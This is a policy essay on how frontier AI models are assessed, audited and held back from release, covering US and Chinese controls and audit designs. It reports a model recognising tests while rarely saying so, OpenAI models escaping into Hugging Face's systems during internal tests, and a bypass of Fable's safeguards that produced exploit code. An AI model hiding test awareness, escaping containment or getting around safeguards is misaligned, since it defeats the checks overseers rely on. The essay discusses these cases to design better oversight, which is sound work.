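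Reading a model's answers and reasoning is not enough to detect whether it has recognized a test. According to IAPS, the British institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 could correctly identify tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests and mentioned them more often.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that testers need access to a model's internal workings. They could look for the pattern of activity that appears when the model recognizes a test, artificially weaken it, and run the same tests again. If the model starts to misbehave, its earlier good behavior depended on recognizing the test. Apollo's business is running such tests, so it would benefit from a rule that required this access. Its argument is still convincing, because the alternative, making tests more realistic, becomes harder as models get better at noticing small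 differences from real use.

### What a rule can require in response

Rule-makers have three main ways to deal with these failures.

| Requirement | How an inspector can check it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort in testing | Repeat some tests with more attempts and computing power, and see whether scores rise | Good behavior that depends on recognising the test |
| Repeat testing after release | Compare the dates of tests with the dates of updates and new tools | Harm that occurs before the next test |
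| Safety margin | Compare the results with a margin the company set beforehand | Errors that nobody knows how to estimate |

Requiring companies to keep testing until extra effort makes little difference to the results would be better than setting a minimum number of days. A minimum is the simplest rule on effort, but companies can waste the days. If the model in the earlier example broke into 9 networks with one attempt each, 17 with ten and 24 with a hundred, its score would still be rising and the company would not have found the model's limit. This kind of testing is expensive, so the rule should apply only to the most serious risks. For tests of behavior, a rule could also require companies to weaken the model's ability to recognize tests and report how the results change.

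Repeat testing catches problems that appear only over time. Companies that sign the Code must update their assessment when something undermines its conclusions, such as further training, new tools, a serious incident or a better test method. They must finish the new assessment before releasing any deliberate change to a model. They must also send the AI Office an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The duty to update when conclusions are undermined is probably more useful than the fixed schedule, because companies now replace models so quickly. Anthropic, for example, moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November 2026.

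The Institute for Security and Technology would go further and rely more for safety on staged release, with live monitoring and repeated approval, than on testing beforehand. A company might give a model to 1,000 vetted customers for a month before offering it to everyone. Their work would show how the model behaves in real use, which tests are meant to imitate. Staged release works well for finding frequent, fairly harmless misbehavior. It is much less suitable for a rare failure that could kill thousands of people, and it cannot work once a developer has published the weights.

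Safety margins are the most direct response to uncertainty, but they burden harmless users, as Anthropic's stricter cyber filters do. Margins are easiest to set for measurable errors, such as those from the small sample in the water company example, but nobody knows how many points to subtract when a model suspected it was being tested.

As with training techniques, a legislature should leave most of these details out of the statute. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and the institute is working with developers on methods that could later become formal standards. But if a company cannot show that a model is below a threshold, because its tests are saturated or the model recognises them, the statute could require it to add the protections that the threshold calls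 for. Several companies, including Anthropic, did this voluntarily in 2025. As tests become less informative, such a rule would apply to more models, including some harmless ones, and companies would have a strong reason to pay for better tests.

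## Choosing who carries out the assessment

Every step of a risk assessment leaves room for judgment, so the result depends partly on who makes the judgments. Developers will always do most of the testing, because they cannot build a model without testing it. A rule-maker therefore has to decide who, if anyone, checks the developers' work. The checker could be a government body, an outside auditor paid by the developer, or an independent evaluator who works inside the company.

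| | Developer alone | Government body | Auditor paid by the developer | Evaluator inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete | Whatever the law or agreement provides | Whatever the contract provides | Close to an employee's |
| Skill | Knows the model best | Strong on weapons and cyberattacks if well funded | Uneven, with few experienced firms | High, but very few people can do it |
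| Independence | None | From the company, but not from politicians | Weak if the company also picks the auditor | Better, but the company can end the access |
| Speed | Immediate | Days to months | Weeks to months | Continuous once in place |
| Secrecy | Few new people learn secrets | Can handle classified material | Some secrets leave the company | Sees the most, but on the company's premises |
| Cost | Staff time | Tens of millions of dollars a year in public money | About $300,000 to over $1 million per audit | Mostly staff time on both sides |

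The argument for relying on the developer is that nobody else has comparable access or can work as fast. But its staff want the release to go ahead, and even careful engineers miss flaws in systems they built. One METR researcher, for example, found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring that the company had not known about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that publishing more information would only partly make up for these problems, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret.

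### Government testing in the United States and Britain

Five developers have voluntary testing agreements with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI reached theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the new agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* and said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The total appears to include tests done after release, so it does not show how many models CAISI examined early enough to influence a launch.

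Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what a model could do for someone who got around those safeguards. Experts from other agencies take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. The best reason to involve a government is that a private firm usually can't compare a model's advice with secret knowledge about weapons, and it would be unwise to give many firms that knowledge. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, notes that CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI found vulnerabilities that the companies then patched.

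CAISI is very small for this job. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios probably differ because estimates of CAISI's budget differ. The Institute for Progress puts its operating budget at $15 million. Either way, the British budget comes to roughly $80 million to $90 million.

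Estimates of the funding CAISI needs are close to the British level or above it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, suggested nearly $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up an enlarged centre with its own secure computing. The top annual figure is less than the cost of one large training run.

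#### Independence from politicians

A government body does not need a developer's money, but it answers to politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director resigned within months, and in November the head of NIST was still filling in as director. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or hide awkward findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

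CAISI's mandate creates a less obvious conflict. The body is now officially called CAISSI, because President Trump has told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to test for "demonstrable risks", but also to help ensure American dominance of international standards and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. Officials whose job includes promoting American AI may find it awkward to announce that an American model is dangerous. The mandate's examples of demonstrable risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and do not include loss of control.

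In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume, arguing that open findings benefit later researchers (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The ban was either partial or temporary, because NIST's site has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. CAISI also still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. But general guidance and reports on Chinese models do little to help the public judge American developers.

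The rules for the testing are also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it. Officials have good reason to hide the details of a cyberattack test, since companies could train for it and criminals could learn from it. They have much less reason to hide which models they tested, for how long, and the broad results. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell a thorough test from a token one, or find out whether officials discovered a danger and did nothing.

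The UK's AI Security Institute has been more open, publishing its results on Mythos 5.2 and disclosing the incident involving its own test agents. British testing is also voluntary, so the institute depends on companies that could stop sharing their models. Its experience so far shows that a government tester can publish useful results without losing access.

Some critics worry more about delay. Carvao quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who warned that innovation could "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants reviews to take a few days or weeks. A legal deadline would address this concern, but an agency with $10 million a year would probably meet the deadline by testing less. Carvao wants Congress to set time limits, define which risks the tests cover and protect the testers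 from political interference. That seems better than leaving these matters to agreements that a new administration can rewrite.

### Auditors paid by the developer

Using outside auditors saves public money and lets several firms compete on skill. But the developer being audited is also the customer, and there are very few such customers. If an audit firm has four frontier developers as clients, all paying the same fee, losing one over a harsh report would cut its revenue by a quarter. An accounting firm with a thousand clients paying equal fees would lose 0.1%.

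Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for an easy review, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. The money for the most demanding audits would have to come from someone other than the company. A levy on developers could provide it, with a regulator assigning the auditors. The researchers also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the growth of this market, but these proposals would constrain their employers too.

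#### What different audits can establish

An audit can mean anything from reading a company's documents to inspecting its hardware. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
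| 2: moderate | Months | Selective reporting of results; careless practice in the areas examined | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

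The company in the earlier example promised a filter that blocks 95% of a set of dangerous requests but released its model with one that blocked 88%. If the company claimed to have met its target, an auditor at the first level would probably accept the claim, because such an audit relies heavily on the company's own statements. At the second level, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads the records of the release decision, and confirms that the model being tested is the one customers use. That auditor would have a good chance of discovering that the filter blocked only 88%. An auditor at either level could miss a second, more capable model that the company had concealed.

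The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, in the near term, for the companies closest to the state of the art. The second level looks like the right minimum for a law that makes frameworks binding, because the main reason to check a framework is to find out whether the company follows it. At $1 million, it would add 0.25% to the cost of a $400 million training run. The third level is very difficult today and the fourth is not yet feasible. According to the paper, verifying an agreement between the United States and China might eventually require the fourth.

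### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who tests a model through an outside connection learns little about how the company uses it internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has to systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's own offices. American law already provides for on-site inspectors at nuclear plants, banks and meat producers.

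METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 were the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The second came after OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems in July, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days working at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to analyse that they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working on site is not enough if assessors have too little access or time.

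Most of the paper is about those terms. It poses seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle before the work starts.

| Question | Main options | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions; whether models are aligned | All three at first, and more later |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | The same access as employees who do similar work |
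| How long do they stay? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When do they come? | When the company chooses; at intervals; after events; unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; a bare statement; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
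| Where do they take serious concerns? | A senior employee; the board; a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and the government if both fail |

The publication rule matters most for the public. It would let the company remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether the omissions affect their conclusions. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's study of the company's research speed show why this is difficult. The proposal from Charnock and colleagues would not have prevented those redactions, but with a statement of what they affect, readers would know how much they are taking on trust.

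Embedded evaluators are the best of the four at discovering how a company actually behaves. They can follow up a surprising result the same day, and confidential files can stay on the premises. But their independence is fragile, because a company that dislikes their report can decline to invite them back. People who share an office for months may also become reluctant to embarrass each other. Rotating the evaluators and giving them a legal right of access would help with these problems.

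The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix quickly. METR took part in both early assessments: the longer study at Anthropic and the joint risk assessment of four companies. If one nonprofit checks most of the industry, its assessments will miss the same kinds of problems at every company it checks.

Company leaders have promised more access, but their promises are not legally binding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to a continuing arrangement, and Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

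### What the statutes require

New York and California both considered a mandatory outside audit and dropped it. Their laws now require large developers only to describe how they use third parties.

Illinois kept the audit in SB 315, which requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", starting in 2028. The auditor checks the company's conduct against the statute and the company's own framework, so even a rigorous audit could leave a weak standard in place.

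Opponents of such a duty can argue that there are too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards for them to apply, so companies would be buying certificates of little value. Brundage and colleagues take both problems seriously and warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. But when assessments are voluntary, developers have a great deal of influence over when they happen, what they cover and what gets published. Auditors are also unlikely to hire and train staff for customers who may never come. The Illinois timetable is a reasonable answer to both sides' concerns, because it guarantees demand but gives auditors about eighteen months from the law's signing to prepare.

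The EU Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to the companies' own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

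The second exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release. It also gives a company a reason to offer evaluators too little time or access, because the company's search for an evaluator fails if they refuse those terms. The AI Office could close this gap by asking to see the terms the company offered.

### Independent verification organisations

The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act both provide for independent verification organisations, which are officially recognised private bodies that assess developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require only the very largest developers to use them.

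Licensing gives auditors a stronger incentive to report honestly. An auditor with four clients would lose a quarter of its revenue by offending one of them, but it would lose all of it if the government withdrew its licence for a dishonest report. This works only if the regulator checks auditors' work closely enough to catch lenient ones, for instance by repeating some of their tests. Otherwise, companies will tend to choose the most lenient auditors, and the licence will make those auditors' reports look more reliable than they are. Having the regulator assign auditors would be safer than letting companies choose from a list.

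Private verifiers can usually pay more than a government agency and hire faster, which makes them attractive when CAISI has trouble keeping a director. But the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier could confirm that a company kept its promises but couldn't fail it for promising too little. Either the Commerce Department or a separate standards body, such as the one Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed, would have to write the missing standards. Verification could matter more under the MONITOR Act, because an official has to approve the release and could use the findings.

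### The White House accord as a trial

The accord that President Trump signed with six companies on September 29, 2026 will be the first test of outside auditing across much of the American industry. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

Mascellino describes four layers of protection in the two-page text. Each company sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they try to access systems they should not. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Banks and other large companies organise their audits in much the same way, so boards will find the structure familiar.

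The accord had no dates until the companies met Trump's AI task force on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan report what they agreed:

- by December 31, 2026, form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for the technical controls
- by January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
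- also by January 31, "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance

It is easy to verify that a company has met the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor, but this proves very little. Stan notes that the accord sets no date by which auditors must finish. The published terms also leave unclear what would make an auditor independent, what access it would get, which standard it would apply, and whether anyone outside the company would see its report. One signatory could meet the deadline by hiring an accounting firm to read its policies, and another by inviting METR to attack its systems. The accord also sets no consequence if an auditor finds that the controls have failed.

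Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. The accord does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. It would be a more useful basis for legislation if each company published its auditor's name, fee, access and assurance level in January, because legislators could then compare how six companies had carried out the same promise.

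### The OpenAI dismissals and the risk of retaliation

All outside assessors depend on employees talking to them frankly. An auditor at the second assurance level interviews staff to learn how the company makes decisions in practice, and an embedded evaluator does so every day. A company that punishes frank answers can undermine an assessment even if it gives assessors full access to its files.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

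The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, a lead author of the paper on monitoring written reasoning, reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

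Outsiders cannot settle which account is right, because that depends on what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Companies need to stop leaks, and good intentions do not make every disclosure acceptable. But whoever is right, if other employees cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less, and the employee-like access Altman promised will be less useful.

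The company and the assessor could agree in writing on what staff may discuss. The agreement could let staff speak without a manager present and bar the company from punishing them for honest answers within those limits, while still allowing it to discipline anyone who passed the same information to a competitor. A contract may not be enough, since the company writes it and its employees are not parties to it. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to a private evaluator. A law that requires outside assessment should also protect staff who report such dangers to the assessor.

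## How governments have controlled releases in practice

An assessment protects the public only if someone can act on it in time. In 2026 the US government held back models from two companies, although no statute gives it a general power to do so. Since 2023, China has required public AI services to pass a government review. These two cases provide much of the evidence on how government controls before release work.

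### From the Mythos launch to the June order

Anthropic itself imposed the first restriction in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to invited organisations, which could use it to defend their software. The White House then considered restricting releases itself. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, who wanted future models with major security implications to reach the public only "after they've been proven safe", a rule that would have been close to a licensing requirement.

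A draft executive order in May was much milder, but the White House still abruptly postponed the signing after inviting leading AI executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials wanted 14. The order that President Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

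*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who receive the model next.

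The order's 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, although some accounts describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners have the model before everyone else. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous solely because it could help someone make a pathogen.

The order disclaims any authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials cannot use that section of the order to require licenses, but they keep any powers that other laws give them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the disclaimer does not address export controls, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

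### The directive on Mythos and Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes this, the letter's main sentence, from a Bloomberg report. Sources disagree about whether the letter barred foreigners or removed the models from everyone, but under this wording American citizens could legally have gone on using both models inside the United States.

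But the letter also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It therefore disabled both models for everyone.

On June 26, a second letter exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

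#### The reasons for the directive

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

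Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the letter gave no technical details that could be used to contest it. If Anthropic is right, the directive did very little to keep this capability from foreign users, who could get the same help from other models.

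To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for research. The government therefore got more from the directive than a fix for the reported technique, although Anthropic had already been working with officials for weeks.

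#### The legal basis

The letter relied on two legal authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Commerce has often sent private "is informed" letters of this type to companies selling chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

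The hardest legal question is whether letting a customer use a model remotely counts as exporting it, since the customer sends prompts and receives answers but never sees the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote access to software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have this power.

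The government's best reply is that a foreign company could distil the model by collecting enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under export rules, giving a program's compiled code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the directive's legal support is "novel and uncertain". The government's case would be much stronger for the weights themselves, since anyone who has them has the technology.

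The directive also went through little formal process. In its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice procedure in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the directive, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

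### OpenAI's limited preview

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

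OpenAI began the preview on June 26. It said it had shared the participants' names with the government, while Axios described the participants as government-approved. These accounts differ on who controlled access, because a company that only reports its choices still controls them. OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend against cyberattacks.

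CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the company had a "green light", and the public release followed on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. The White House rejected the "green light" description. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official who insisted that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

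### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it did not publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the June order classified the cyber tests and the threshold but not the framework itself. An official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

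More than ten companies reviewed the framework at the White House the next day. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that officials told the companies the government would not test open-weight models for now. The tests therefore exclude models that developers cannot withdraw once released. The article adds that the White House had put no single department or official in charge. Five Democratic senators wrote to ask for the standards behind the tests and the grounds for the action against Anthropic.

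Smaller developers also had reason to complain. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it cannot plan around a threshold it doesn't know. Trusted partners also gain a commercial advantage if they can use a strong model weeks before their competitors.

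CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Later that month the administration turned to the accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which does not require the government to approve releases. Developers have continued to release stronger models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 in November. Without the framework, outsiders cannot judge whether the government treated those releases consistently.

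### Licensing without a statute

In August the liberal think tank Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though it acknowledged that no single step does. It argued that after the action against Anthropic, every other developer knew what might happen if it refused a request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, made a similar point to Yicai, describing a programme that is voluntary in name but leaves companies no room to refuse.

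For Anthropic, the claim is close to literally true. The June letter required a licence, and when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)). This is hard to reconcile with the claim that release decisions belong entirely to the companies. But the required licence was legally an export licence for two named models, and Anthropic had needed no permission to launch them.

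The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. Its request came 13 days after the directive, so fear of similar treatment is a plausible motive. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had begun working with the administration on this release before Anthropic's shutdown. Companies also have other reasons to cooperate, such as government contracts and an interest in avoiding a disaster. The system is probably best described as voluntary but backed by a legal threat of uncertain strength.

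The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and judicial review. Its main worry is that officials could abuse their power over releases, for example by secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or by holding back a company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but outsiders could not rule them out if the process were secret.

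Suspicion of unequal treatment was already high because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February after a contract dispute. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks after the directive weakened the theory that it was singling Anthropic out. However, OpenAI received its request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after its model had launched. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether this difference reflected the models, the timing or politics.

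Anthropic also had no clear way to appeal. The letter set no test the company could pass to get the controls lifted, and the June order creates no rights enforceable in court. A company could challenge an export control directly, but a lawsuit might take longer than the restriction lasts. Anthropic chose to negotiate. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute, but argued that this directive did not meet that standard.

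### China's assessment and filing

China's release controls have a clearer legal basis and a very different purpose. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Carvao notes that providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

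The provider first tests its service or hires someone to test it. It then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with material such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials try the model themselves, and the national regulator makes the final decision. Although the process is called filing, a provider must complete it before opening the service to the public. An app built on a model that has already passed can use a simpler local registration.

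A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the tests:

- people check at least 4,000 samples of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable
- the model answers at least 1,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable
- it must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer
- it must refuse no more than 5% of a set of ordinary questions, including ones about Chinese politics and culture

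The last test is sensible because a provider could otherwise pass by making the model refuse almost everything. But the 31 risks mostly concern political and social content, and the standard sets no specific tests for weapons, malware or self-replication. If 1,000 questions were spread evenly over the 31 risks, each would get about 32. The pass mark allows 100 bad answers, so a model could fail every question on three risks and still pass. This tolerance may be reasonable for offensive remarks, but not for instructions that could help someone start a pandemic.

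By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year, and by March 2025 the total was 346. The current figure is certainly higher. Because the register counts services, it includes many products that are far from the frontier. The 2024 registrations show that a state can review about 20 services a month when providers do most of the testing against a fixed checklist. Reviews of dangerous capabilities might be slower, because no comparable checklist exists for them.

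### What a gate delays and what it misses

| Model | Government action | Known delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export licence requirement three days after launch | 19 days offline |
| Mythos 5 | The same, with exemptions from June 26 | At least 14 days offline |
| GPT-5.6 | Request for a limited preview | 13 days between preview and public release |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu, China) | Approval before public launch | 168 days between unveiling and public launch |

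Ernie Bot waited 152 of its 168 days before the Chinese measures took effect, so the figure mostly reflects a company waiting for rules. It is also a single case from the Chinese system's first weeks. The American delays are short, but they may not be typical either, since senior officials were dealing with only two companies.

Recalling a model does much more damage than reviewing it before launch for a similar length of time. Fable was offline for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was delayed by 13. But Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers had already built into their work, with 90 minutes' notice, while OpenAI's customers only had to wait for a new one. The Fable recall did show that a government can get a closed model offline within hours, which would be valuable in a real emergency.

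The Chinese and American controls both miss some of the most serious risks. China's measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering to the public, and the American framework deals with release, so neither covers internal tests like the one that OpenAI's models escaped in July. Chinese developers can also publish weights for download abroad, because the filing requirement applies to services offered to the public in China.

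A government that can block a model's release can also use that power to influence other things the model does. China's approval test officially covers political content. The Center for American Progress fears that an American administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a company that needed quick approval would have a strong reason to agree and keep quiet.

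## Designing the power to approve, delay or stop a release

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave Anthropic no test to pass and no clear way to appeal. A statute can provide both in advance. It also has to specify whether the developer must prove that a model is safe or the government must prove that it is dangerous, and what happens if officials miss their deadline.

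### Four basic designs

Under a notice-only rule, a developer tells the government or the public about a model and can then release it. SB 53's transparency reports work this way.

Under a fixed waiting period, the developer files its test results and then waits, perhaps for 30 days. Officials who want to prevent the release have to act before the period ends. The United States reviews large company mergers in much the same way.

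If the law requires a licence, the developer cannot release the model until it has persuaded a regulator to approve it.

Under a system of stop orders, a developer can release a model whenever it likes, but officials can order the developer to delay, restrict or withdraw the model if they can show that the model is dangerous enough.

| Design | Who must make the case | Standard of danger | Deadline | If the regulator is late | Appeal |
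|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Nobody | None | None | Nothing changes | Nothing to appeal |
| Waiting period | The regulator | Enough concern to justify a longer look | Fixed, often in weeks | The developer can release the model | Against the order that blocks the release |
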